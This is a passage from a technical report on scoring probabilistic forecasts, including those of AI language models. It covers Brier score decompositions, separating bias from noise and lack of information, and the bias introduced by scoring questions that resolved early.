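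Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + within-bin variance of forecasts − 2 × within-bin covariance.

With all the forecasts on the pooled two-speed questions in one bin, reliability falls to 0.0002, resolution is zero, and the three usual terms add up to 0.249, which is 28 percent above the true score of 0.195. The two extra terms, 0.121 and −0.175, make up the difference. They are the forecast variance and covariance terms in Yates's decomposition, because the two formulas are the same when there is only one bin.

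Using only a few bins can also make the three-term sum inaccurate. Stephenson and colleagues tested 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal, and found that with few bins the sum exceeded the real Brier score by up to 25 percent. They recommend adding the extra terms to resolution, which then depends much less on the width of the bins.

Many narrow bins create the opposite problem because, as with expected calibration error, chance misses in small bins don't cancel. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the expected reliability is roughly the sum of f(1 − f) over the bins, divided by the total number of questions. With ten equal bins and 350 questions, this is about 0.005. Chance raises resolution by nearly as much, so the Brier score itself is unaffected. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker,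 2012) offers a correction for these biases.

### Recalibration without bins

A newer method determines the bins from the data. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows why this is useful, using 86 days of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. For one set of forecasts, changing from nine bins to ten or eleven produced drastically different reliability diagrams.

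Their method assumes only that events with higher forecasts do not happen less often. It sorts the questions by forecast and starts with each outcome as its own group. Whenever a group has a higher frequency than the next one up, the method merges the two and averages their outcomes, until the frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise. Statisticians call this isotonic regression. Suppose forecasts of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third outcomes are in the wrong order, so they merge, and the recalibrated forecasts are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

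The evaluator then takes differences between scores, as in Siegert's version. The original forecasts score 0.142, the recalibrated ones 0.10, and a constant forecast of 0.6 scores 0.24. Miscalibration is 0.142 − 0.10 = 0.042 and discrimination is 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14. (Five questions are far too few in practice. The recalibrated forecasts look so good because the method has already seen the outcomes.)

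The terms always add up exactly and are never negative, and the method works with any proper scoring rule, including the logarithmic score. In Niamey, a leading European weather model had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast. The decomposition shows that the model's forecasts still contained information about rain there. Their discrimination, 0.044, was better than that of two of the three rival forecasts, but their miscalibration, 0.066, more than cancelled this advantage. A statistically corrected version of the model had lower miscalibration, 0.018, but also lower discrimination, 0.030.

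Isotonic recalibration doesn't solve the pooling problem. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the terms it produces equal Murphy's if the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises. The pooled two-speed questions meet this condition, with observed frequencies of 0.22 and 0.72, so isotonic recalibration gives the same miscalibration of 0.0094 and discrimination of 0.063.

Pooling can also hide miscalibration when the horizons are equal. The two-speed forecaster gives a probability of 0.36 for every three-month deadline, but 46 percent of the events happen in time in the first round and only 18 percent in the round that starts six months later. When the rounds are scored separately, their reliability terms average 0.021. If an evaluator pools equal numbers of questions from each round, the observed frequency is 32 percent and the reliability term drops to 0.002. No choice of bins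 can separate the rounds, because the forecasts are identical, so the evaluator has to split the questions by date before decomposing the score.

### How AI evaluations use the split

Murphy's split is now common in studies of AI forecasting, but two recent examples don't apply it separately to each horizon.

Li and colleagues report the decomposition for Claude Opus in their Polymarket study. The model scored 0.207 on questions that had resolved by the end of 2024, whose answers it might have seen in training, and 0.193 on questions that resolved after June 2025. The decomposition explains most of this seemingly odd improvement on questions the model couldn't have memorised.

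| | Resolved by end of 2024 | Resolved after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

Uncertainty fell by 0.018 because the later outcomes were less evenly balanced, and this drop is larger than the improvement in the score. The model's calibration (reliability) improved, but it became worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones (resolution). Without the uncertainty term, its performance was slightly worse on the later questions. The changes in reliability and resolution are only suggestive, because the confidence intervals for both overlap between the two periods.

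Li and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the later questions alike, whether they resolved weeks or months after the model's training data ended. Because the models had no news search, that gap works much like a forecast horizon. Some of the resolution of 0.034 could therefore come from differences between questions with short and long gaps, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how much.

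Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, propose a benchmark in which AI agents forecast Polymarket questions and a public blockchain records their answers before the outcomes are known. Its main measure, the Alpha Score, is the market price's Brier score minus the agent's. Both answer the same questions, so uncertainty cancels:

Alpha = (agent's resolution − market's resolution) + (market's reliability − agent's reliability).

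An agent can therefore beat the market by sorting events better or by being better calibrated. In the paper's simulation, one agent has a resolution of 0.065 against the market's 0.058, which outweighs its slightly worse calibration. Another has almost the same resolution as the market but is better calibrated, with a reliability term of 0.005 against the market's 0.008. The agents are named after real models, but the simulation did not measure those models.

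The design pools about 350 forecasts per agent from fifty rounds and sorts them into ten equal bins, with no breakdown by horizon. Agents and traders both know that longer windows contain more events, so pooling horizons raises the resolution of both by a similar amount. Much of this boost cancels in the Alpha Score, which compares agents with the market, but it remains in the resolution figures for individual agents.

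Sample size is a more serious problem for this design. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting a true lead of 0.02 over the market takes about 350 forecasts if the agent typically differs from the price by 0.15, and a lead of 0.01 takes about 1,400. Chance also easily distorts the separate terms. With ten bins and 350 forecasts, even a perfectly calibrated agent would have a reliability of about 0.005, so the second agent's apparent advantage in calibration is close to what chance produces.

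The split between reliability and resolution is more convincing when horizons play no part. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer, before and after seeing an AI model's predictions. In the group that saw the model's original, cautious probabilities, reliability improved from 0.063 to 0.041, clearly more than in the groups that saw recalibrated probabilities or plain yes-or-no predictions. The group's resolution rose by only 0.010, not credibly different from the change in the other groups. These participants had mostly learned to be less extreme, and there was little sign that they had become better at recognising the cells.

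### One score for every decision?

Even a correct decomposition describes only one score, and a user's losses may follow another. Suppose a user can pay 0.2 to prepare for an event, and preparing gains them 1 if it happens. Preparing is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 0.2. At one month, the two-speed forecaster gives a probability of 0.14, so this user never prepares for those events, although 22 percent of them happen. On the pooled questions, the user gains 0.262 per question by following the forecaster. With a constant forecast of 0.47, the user would prepare every time and gain 0.273. Yet the forecaster's Brier score is much better, at 0.195 against 0.249 for the constant forecast. A user who prepares only when the probability is above 0.5 would do better with the forecaster.

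Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, prove that this problem is general. A forecaster that does well on any single score, such as the Brier score, can still leave some users worse off than a constant forecast would. They propose measuring U-calibration error, the largest amount by which a forecaster trails a constant forecast under any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties. If this error becomes negligible per question over time, no user with bounded stakes does much worse by trusting the forecasts than by using a constant forecast. Good calibration guarantees this but isn't necessary for it. This is a modest standard, however, because a constant forecast contains no information about individual questions.

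To meet the higher standard of "calibeating" another forecaster, a forecaster needs a Brier score at least as good as the other's would be with all calibration error removed. It then gains calibration without losing the other's expertise. One simple method is to take all the earlier events to which the other forecaster gave its current probability, and forecast the share that happened. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that calibration under the Brier score carries over to every bounded proper score, but calibeating may not. Calibeating does carry over if the new forecaster's probabilities match the observed frequencies within every combination of its own forecast and the other's.

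Calibeating the two-speed forecaster would improve its pooled Brier score from 0.195 to 0.186. The new forecasts would still give fast and slow events the same probability at each deadline, and would score 0.052 worse than forecasts that distinguished between them.

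## How can bias be told apart from noise and lack of information?

If events that a forecaster gives a probability of 0.9 happen only two thirds of the time, the forecaster's beliefs may be exaggerated, or they may be accurate but reported with random error. These two faults need different corrections, but they look the same on a reliability diagram, and Murphy's decomposition counts both in its reliability term.

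### Overconfident and underconfident on the same data

Two lines of psychological research once seemed to contradict each other. When researchers averaged the probabilities that people stated for events with the same true probability, the averages were too close to 50%, so people looked underconfident. When researchers instead took events with the same stated probability and counted how many turned out as predicted, too few did, so people looked overconfident. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) reanalysed three studies and found both results in the same data, depending only on the method of analysis.

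In a made-up example, a forecaster knows the true probability of each of 300 events, which is always one of three values. It reports the correct value only 60 percent of the time and otherwise reports one of the other two at random.

| | Forecast 0.1 | Forecast 0.5 | Forecast 0.9 | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability 0.1 | 60 events | 20 | 20 | 0.34 |
| True probability 0.5 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0.50 |
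| True probability 0.9 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0.66 |
| Share that happen | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.66 | |

Although the forecaster's beliefs were right every time, it looks underconfident along the rows, because events with a true probability of 0.9 get an average forecast of 0.66. It also looks overconfident down the columns, because only 66 percent of the events it puts at 0.9 happen.

Both results come from regression to the mean. No event has a true probability above 0.9, so error can only lower the forecasts for the most likely events, and every mistaken forecast of 0.9 is too high.

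The columns show how often events happen when the forecaster gives a particular probability, such as 0.9, which is what someone acting on a forecast needs to know. The rows show how strongly the forecaster's reports respond to a real difference in probability. For wars and elections, an evaluator has only the columns, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Overconfidence in the columns is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster overreacts to what it reads.

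Random error can also mislead an evaluator who compares easy and hard questions. Many studies found people overconfident on hard sets of general-knowledge questions and underconfident on easy ones. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that much of this pattern is an artefact. In their simplest example, people state an average confidence of 0.75 on every set and would get 75 percent right in the long run. By luck, they get 80 percent right on some sets and 70 percent on others. They then appear underconfident on the first sets, which look easy, and overconfident on the second, which look hard. When Juslin and colleagues controlled for this effect and for errors at the ends of the probability scale, the pattern almost vanished from the studies they reviewed.

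Harvey (1997) objects that people who explain overconfidence away as random error use the word for a different phenomenon from the one that psychologists set out to explain. The objection is fair, but an evaluator still needs to know the cause of overconfidence to choose how to correct it.

Suppose the forecaster in the table makes a new random error each time it answers. Its single forecasts have a Brier score of 0.271, which is worse than always saying 0.5. If a user asks many times about each event and averages the answers, the averages settle at 0.34, 0.50 and 0.66, and the score improves to 0.182. The averages are underconfident in both directions. For example, the events with an average of 0.66 happen 90 percent of the time.

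*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) describes a common method that multiplies a forecast's log-odds by a slope and adds an intercept. The intercept corrects forecasts that are consistently too high or too low, and the slope corrects forecasts that are too extreme or too close to 50%. In the example, a single forecast needs a slope of 0.30, which moves it towards 50%, but the average of many forecasts needs a slope of 3.3, which moves it away from 50%. Estimating the slope on single forecasts and applying it to averages would therefore make the averages worse.

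### Three parameters on a hidden scale

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model that estimates bias, noise and lack of information separately. The paper introduces the model with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads, which is 0.25.

A forecaster who hears the result of the first toss says 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads. These forecasts vary because the forecaster has information. A forecaster who doesn't hear the result, and who thinks that heads has a probability of 0.6, always says 0.36. Those forecasts are biased.

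A third forecaster hears two results and believes both belong to the game, but only one does. It forecasts 1 after two heads and 0 otherwise. Its average forecast is 0.25, so it has no bias. Its forecasts have a variance of 0.1875, but their covariance with the outcome is only 0.0625. This is the same covariance as the first forecaster's, so the two forecasters have the same information. The remaining 0.125 of the variance is noise unrelated to the outcome.

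The full model applies these definitions on a hidden scale. Each event has a score Z\*, normally distributed with variance 1, and happens if Z\* is above zero. The forecaster forms an impression Z of that score, also normally distributed. Then

- bias = average of Z − average of Z\*
- information = covariance of Z and Z\*, between 0 (none) and 1 (omniscience)
- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*, which is 0 or more
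- forecast = Φ(Z / √(1 − information)),

where Φ turns a score into a probability using the standard normal curve.

The last line assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. Without this assumption, nobody could estimate the parameters, because a forecaster that knew its impressions were noisy would moderate its forecasts, making them look exactly like noise-free forecasts based on less information.

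Bias in this model means giving too much or too little probability to "yes", so the evaluator has to word the questions consistently. Satopää and colleagues recoded theirs so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Separate tests are needed to tell whether forecasters lean towards the outcomes they want.

The model also counts overconfidence as noise. Random error makes forecasts too extreme, as in the table of 300 events, and the model attributes all excess extremeness to random error. A forecaster that always exaggerates in the same way can therefore get the same noise estimate as an erratic one.

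To compare two forecasters, the evaluator calculates each one's expected Brier score under the model and divides the difference among bias, noise and information. If the parameters are changed one at a time, each one's share depends on the order. In the paper's example, half of all events happen. One forecaster has no information and unlimited noise, so it says 0 or 1 at random and has a Brier score of 0.5. The other is omniscient and scores 0. If the first forecaster loses its noise first, its score drops to 0.25, and gaining information removes the other 0.25. If it gains information first, its score stays at 0.5 until the noise is removed, then drops to 0. The model uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages over all possible orders, which attributes 0.375 to noise and 0.125 to information.

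Satopää and colleagues applied this to a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence from 2011 to 2015. Thirty days before resolution, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for untrained individuals. Relative to the untrained group's expected score, lower noise reduced the superforecasters' expected score by 23.5 percent, lower bias by 15 percent and better information by 8 percent.

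These percentages are shares of the model's expected score, which can differ from the actual score. The published contributions imply an expected score of at least 0.23 for the untrained individuals, whose actual score was 0.19. The ranking of the three causes may still be correct despite this difference, but the percentages are less exact than they look.

### Asking a language model five times

Noise is hard to tell from differences in knowledge among human forecasters, because when two people disagree, one may have read something the other missed. A language model can answer the same question several times with the same background material. Its answers differ because it picks words partly at random, and those random choices can't depend on an outcome that is still unknown. The spread among the answers is therefore noise in the statistical model's sense, and an evaluator can measure it without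 waiting for the outcome.

The spread gives only a minimum, however. If the language model misreads a question the same way every time, its answers will agree but all be wrong. Averaging also removes only the errors that differ between answers. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging of human forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information.

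### One model trained with five scores

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the model in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* to study how training affects an AI forecaster's errors. All proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts, but they penalise particular errors by different amounts, so limited training with different rules might produce different forecasters.

They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, separately with each of five scoring rules: the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores, and two beta scores. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast. Beta scores concentrate the penalty on a chosen part of the probability scale. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, while Beta(8,8) emphasises those near 0.5 and hardly distinguishes a forecast of 0.1 from one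 of 0.01.

The 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions came from news events, with forecast horizons of 7 to 90 days. The language model read summaries of articles published before the forecast date. It made eight forecasts on each training question, and the training reinforced the better-scoring ones, as in the *AlphaBet* experiment. Turtel and colleagues left out the division by the group's spread, which had distorted confidence in that earlier experiment. They then collected five answers to each test question.

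The last three columns of the table show how much each component improved on the untrained model, as a percentage of that model's expected Brier score. A negative value means the component got worse.

| Trained with | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Discrimination | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.751 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.741 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
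| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.737 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.735 | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.737 | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.725 | | | |

28.5 percent of the test events happened, so a constant forecast of 0.285 would have scored 0.204. The untrained model beat that score by 0.018, and the best of the trained models beat it by 0.039.

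Lower bias was the largest part of the improvement under every rule, though only just for Beta(8,8). The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, which suggests that the untrained model's probabilities were too high on average.

The Brier-trained and log-trained models have almost the same Brier score, but the Brier-trained model gained more information, while the log-trained model became less noisy and better calibrated.

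These results come from a single training run per rule, and chance affects every run. Turtel and colleagues therefore repeated the Brier and logarithmic training with three random seeds each. This time the order reversed, and the log-trained models had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662 for the Brier-trained models. Runs with the same rule differed by up to 0.0047, about nine times the original gap between the two rules, so that gap is not evidence that either rule is better.

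The difference in profile held up better. Relative to the log-trained models, the Brier-trained ones gained 2.5 percent from information but lost 2.3 percent to noise and 1.2 percent to bias. The profiles of the other three rules still come from one run each. They may also depend on settings that nobody tuned separately for each rule, and on answer length, which averaged 363 tokens (word fragments) for the spherical model and 2,692 for Beta(8,8).

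Over the three seeds, the Brier-trained models discriminated no better than the log-trained ones, even though they had more information. Both can be true because noise scrambles the ranking of events. A user may be able to recover some of the information by asking the same question several times. In the original runs, taking the median of five answers widened the Brier-trained model's lead in discrimination from 0.010 to 0.019.

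### Where errors on fast and slow events go

Satopää and colleagues assume that the expected levels of bias, information and noise are the same for every event. If a forecaster's probabilities are too low for fast events and too high for slow ones, the model can't represent these as two opposite biases, so the errors must appear in the model's other terms. Satopää and colleagues warn that the noise term may capture systematic effects the model leaves out. Neither they nor Turtel and colleagues test this case, so what follows is an inference from the model's equations.

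The forecaster in the two-speed example uses one hazard rate for everything. Fitting the model to its forecasts by maximum likelihood, with equal numbers of one-month and twelve-month questions in the pooled set, gives these values.

| | 1 month | 12 months | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −0.32 | +0.38 | +0.03 |
| Information | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Noise | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

At a single deadline every event gets the same forecast, so information and noise are both zero. Bias is the net error over fast and slow events. The opposite errors on the two kinds of event appear only as missing information, because a forecaster that could recognise the fast events would have information above zero.

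In the pooled set the two biases nearly cancel, and the fit counts the gap between the deadlines as information, much as Murphy's formula counted it as resolution. But the forecasts, 0.14 and 0.83, are further apart than the true shares, 0.22 and 0.72. The fit treats the excess as noise, even though this forecaster calculates each answer from a formula and would give the same one every time.

Suppose a forecaster uses rates of 0.3 for fast events and 0.08 for slow ones, when the true rates are 0.5 and 0.05. At any one deadline, its forecasts for fast and slow events will be too close together. The model can't represent this, because noise can make forecasts too extreme, but the amount of noise would have to be negative to make them too moderate. The narrow range of forecasts will mostly show up in the fit as a lack of information, even though the forecaster correctly identifies which events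 are fast.

Asking an AI system the same question several times can reveal systematic error that was misclassified as noise. If the estimated noise is much larger than the spread among those repeated answers can explain, the excess comes from differences between questions, and the evaluator should check whether it varies with the deadline or the decay class.

Turtel and colleagues' results suggest such a gap. The Beta(8,8) forecaster was noisier than the untrained one in the model's estimates. But taking the median of five answers improved its Brier score by only 0.003, compared with 0.007 for the untrained forecaster, so its answers seem to have varied less. Much of its estimated noise may therefore be a repeated error, such as consistent overconfidence. Differences in speed could also explain it, but the published results don't separate the horizons. Another possibility is that its answers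 vary among very small probabilities, where differences are large on the hidden scale but barely affect the Brier score.

The more direct remedy is to fit the model separately for each horizon and decay class. Satopää and colleagues did this by horizon for the human tournament, fitting the model separately to each of the last 60 days before resolution. At the start of that period, the average forecasts of superforecasters and of ordinary trained teams were both above the actual frequency of change. The superforecasters' average later fell below it, while the ordinary teams' did not. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some superforecasters rounded small probabilities down to zero in the hope of winning. A single fit to all 60 days would have averaged the superforecasters' early positive bias with their later negative one.

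Separate fits need enough questions in each group. In simulations with 100 questions, the typical error in a parameter was always below 0.14 and usually below 0.05. Errors of that size are small enough to distinguish a bias of −0.32 from one of +0.38. Those simulations imitated a tournament with about 75 forecasters in each group, so estimates from five answers by one language model would be less precise.

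## What goes wrong when questions are scored before all of them could resolve?

Comparing a forecaster's errors across horizons requires many questions with distant deadlines, which are slow to resolve. Evaluators who can't wait usually score only the questions that have resolved so far. This can make a perfect forecaster look biased, because a question such as "Will X happen by 2030?" can resolve yes on any day but usually resolves no only at the deadline.

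### Early yeses

Suppose every event has a constant hazard rate of 0.05 a month, and the forecaster knows this. The forecaster gives a probability of 0.139 to each of 1,000 events with three-month deadlines and 0.451 to each of 1,000 with twelve-month deadlines. After three months, about 139 events in each group have happened. Every question in the first group has resolved, but the only questions resolved in the second group are the 139 or so whose events have happened.

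| What the evaluator scores after three months | Questions | Average forecast | Share counted as yes | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions whose deadline has passed | 1,000 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0 |
| All resolved questions | 1,139 | 0.177 | 0.244 | −0.067 |
| All questions, with open ones counted as no | 2,000 | 0.295 | 0.139 | +0.156 |

The forecasts are exactly right, but they look too low if the evaluator scores only the resolved questions and too high if the evaluator counts unresolved questions as "no". The error also depends on how the questions are worded. "Will the ceasefire last until 2030?" can resolve early only as "no", so scoring a set of such questions early makes perfect forecasts look too high.

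Early scoring can also make a forecaster whose probabilities are too high look as if they are too low. The forecaster in the two-speed example, which used one hazard rate for fast and slow events, was 0.11 too high on twelve-month deadlines. Suppose an evaluator scores only the twelve-month questions that resolved within the first three months. All of them resolved yes, and about 85 percent are fast events. The forecaster gave each a probability of 0.83, so its forecasts look 0.17 too low.

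Lehmann (2025) demonstrated the problem in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* by simulating 100,000 independent events. Each event had its own normal distribution of possible dates and a random deadline, and the forecaster gave the exact probability that the event would happen by its deadline. Lehmann scored the questions resolved so far at ten moments, from a tenth of the way through the simulated period to its end. The forecasts looked too low until the last moment, when every deadline had passed and the reliability curve lay almost exactly on the diagonal.

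Lehmann then analyzed 435,259 Metaculus forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 events that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines after that date. One was the Taliban's capture of the presidential palace in Kabul, which had a deadline of September 2026 but happened in 2021. Including these 35 events raised the observed frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points (p < 0.01).

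Lehmann notes that the direction of this shift was certain because all 35 questions had to resolve yes. The size is also close to what arithmetic predicts. If about 28 percent of the other questions resolved yes, 35 extra yeses would raise the overall share by about 1.2 points. Those 35 questions were only 1.7 percent of the total. A younger data set, with more of its deadlines still ahead, could be much further off.

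### The same selection in AI benchmarks

AI evaluations are especially prone to this problem because many are backtests, in which a model answers old questions as if it were still at an earlier date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examined two data sets of questions that had already resolved. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one and 10 percent in the other needed no forecasting, because the fact that they had already resolved gave away the answer.

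One of their examples is a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If an evaluator uses it as a test in 2025, a model that knows the date of the test can work out that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been known until 2026, when she would have turned 100. People who forecast the question in 2021 didn't have that clue. Selecting resolved questions before all of them could resolve can therefore inflate a model's score and make the human crowd look miscalibrated on the same questions.

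Newer benchmarks can still have this problem. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tests AI agents on 287 questions as if the date were 1 July 2026. The deadlines ran up to 184 days ahead, but every outcome was known by 17 September, 78 days after the forecast date. A question about whether something would happen within 184 days could therefore enter this set only by resolving early. Other late deadlines are harmless because they only allow extra time for a scheduled statistic to be published.

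Wang and colleagues also built a set of 300 Polymarket questions from March 2026, with deadlines up to 671 days ahead, or about January 2028. Only 22 percent resolved yes, so early yeses don't dominate the set. One reason may be that some markets are about rival candidates, and a candidate who drops out produces an early no. Because the set contains both early yeses and early noes, the direction of the distortion is hard to guess.

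Researchers can easily select questions this way without noticing, because forecasting platforms let them request resolved questions directly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of whether language models make correlated errors, obtained its 568 Metaculus questions like this. Its other stated criteria were a clear outcome, a community forecast and at least 20 forecasters, and none concerned the scheduled deadline.

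### Selecting by deadline

Evaluators can avoid this error by including a question only if its scheduled deadline had passed when they collected the data. A question that resolved yes early still has to wait until its deadline passes. In the example with 2,000 questions, this rule leaves only the three-month group and removes the error. Paleka and colleagues recommend a similar rule for backtests, which is to include only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by now.

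The drawback is that the evaluator discards known outcomes, 139 in the example and 35 in Lehmann's data. All of them come from questions with distant deadlines, which are the ones needed to test whether a forecaster's error changes sign with the horizon. A benchmark that started six months ago can't test one-year forecasts at all.

Sometimes waiting is impractical. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the probabilities of large earthquakes in California over the next 30 years. In 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, where the forecast had put the chance of one above 6.7 at less than 10 percent. Nobody can properly score these forecasts until 2038. Lehmann suggests an approximation for such cases, which is to assume that the risk is the same every year. A 10 percent chance over 30 years then becomes 3.8 percent over the first 11, and the evaluator can compare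 such figures with the record for every area, including those that had no earthquake. The evaluator wouldn't need this assumption if the forecaster had given a probability for each year. (The next section covers forecasts of that kind, and scores that adjust for censoring.)

### Forecasters who want to be paid early

Early resolution can also distort the forecasts themselves because, as discussed earlier, impatient forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate. Hoga and Lehmann's simplest example is a best-of-three series in which Alice has won the first match.

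If each remaining match is a coin toss, Alice wins the series in the second match with probability 0.5 and in the third with probability 0.25, so the honest forecast is 0.75. The forecaster gets a fixed payment minus a Brier penalty as soon as the series is over. Suppose that it values money after the second match 1 + r times as much as money after the third. If it reports G, its expected penalty, weighted by how much it cares, is

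0.5(1 + r)(1 − G)² + 0.25(1 − G)² + 0.25G².

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best report:

G = (0.75 + 0.5r) / (1 + 0.5r).

The report is the honest 0.75 when r = 0, 0.762 when r = 0.1, and 0.80 when r = 0.5. For other events, the honest probability replaces 0.75 and the probability of an early yes replaces 0.5. If the question is whether Bob will win, the report for r = 0.5 falls from an honest 0.25 to 0.20, because Bob can lose early but not win early.

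To test whether people behave like this, Hoga and Lehmann sorted 2,005 Metaculus questions by hand. In 775 of them, the outcome had a fixed date, as in an election. In another 798, the event could happen before the deadline but could not be ruled out until then. To avoid the selection problem, they left out questions with deadlines after the data collection. They studied 202 people who had made many forecasts on both kinds of question.

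When these forecasters gave events a 25 percent chance, 23.2 percent of them happened if the date was fixed and 17.1 percent if it was open. The gap hardly changed when Hoga and Lehmann compared each forecaster only with themselves and balanced the topics. In their fitted model, events that happen 30 percent of the time get an average forecast of 32.9 percent if the date is fixed and 36.4 percent if it is open.

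The gap seems well supported, but impatience may not be its main cause. People who overestimate hazard rates would also forecast too high on open-ended events. Hoga and Lehmann argue against such a cognitive bias by citing 197 questions that could resolve early only as "no", such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup. Forecasts on these tended to be lower than on fixed-date events that happened equally often, as their theory predicts. But someone who overestimates the risk of elimination would also underestimate the chance of winning, so the lower forecasts don't distinguish between the two explanations.

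The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. To move from 32.9 to 36.4 percent, a forecaster must give a yes about 17 percent more weight than a no. The forecasts looked 227 days ahead on average, so if the events that happened came about halfway through, a yes was scored less than four months sooner than a no. By this rough calculation, the forecasters would need a discount rate of more than 60 percent a year. Some may discount reputation points that steeply, but overestimated hazard rates probably explain part of the gap.

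Of the remedies they consider, Hoga and Lehmann prefer withholding the reward until a fixed date, even if the event happens earlier. But forecasters may care little about a reward that is many years away.

### Does this apply to a trained model?

The argument applies to an AI forecaster only if its training gives early yeses more weight than later noes. A training program normally calculates rewards from a stored list of outcomes, so a question that took a year to resolve counts as much as one that took a week. The incentive would appear if developers gave less reward for questions that resolved later.

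Published training methods show little sign of this. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model trained partly on about 2,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The reward on these was the negative Brier score, with a penalty for badly formatted answers and no discount for late resolution. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses the current Polymarket price as the target for events that are still open, so training can proceed before they resolve. A model trained this way could still learn the effects of traders' impatience on the price. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), many of the training questions resolve within three to seven days, and the reward comes from another model that grades the forecaster's work, so discounting would have almost no effect.

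Selection is more likely to cause the same error. If developers train on whichever questions have resolved so far, they include those that resolved yes early but leave out those that have yet to resolve no. In the example with 2,000 questions, every twelve-month question that has resolved is a yes, so the model would get the best reward by answering 1 to all of them instead of 0.451. Developers can prevent this by filtering training questions by deadline, just as evaluators should filter test questions.

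### Averaging over a question's lifetime

Forecasters often revise their answers while a question is open, so an evaluator has to decide which forecast to score. Scoring the average forecast over the question's lifetime makes well-calibrated forecasters look underconfident.

Suppose a forecaster gives a coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads on the first day, then sees the result and moves to 100 or 0 percent for the second and final day. The forecaster is calibrated at every moment. But its average forecast is 75 percent whenever the coin lands heads and 25 percent whenever it lands tails, so an evaluator using these averages would find that events forecast at 75 percent always happen and those forecast at 25 percent never do. Nobody could have calculated the average on the first day, because it depends on the result.

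On deadline questions, the same averaging can make a forecaster seem to know which events will happen. With a hazard rate of 0.05 a month and a twelve-month deadline, as before, a forecaster correctly lowers its forecast from 0.45 towards zero as time runs out. If the evaluator averages each question's forecasts up to the moment of resolution, an event that happens after three months has an average of 0.41, and one that doesn't happen by the deadline has an average of 0.25. Every event that happens before the deadline has an average above 0.25, so the averages separate the yeses from the noes perfectly, even though the forecaster gave every open event the same probability at any given time.

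Averaging the scores instead of the forecasts is safer, but the evaluator must fix the weight of each day in advance. Suppose an event has a 0.2 chance of happening at the end of the first month and a 0.2 chance of happening at the end of the second, when the question closes. The honest forecast in the first month is 0.4. If the evaluator averages the monthly scores up to resolution, the first month's score counts in full when the event comes early and only half otherwise. The best report for the first month is then

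(0.2 + 0.1) / (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.5.

Hoga and Lehmann's formula gives the same result for r = 1, although this forecaster isn't impatient. The averaging alone doubles the weight of an early yes. Training a model on such an average would reward exaggeration, whatever the order of the rewards.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the danger with a question about whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Because the question can only resolve early as a yes, a forecaster could start near 100 percent and lower the forecast later. To prevent this, Metaculus averages scores over a question's whole scheduled period and enters zero for the time after an early resolution, so each day has the same weight however the question turns out.

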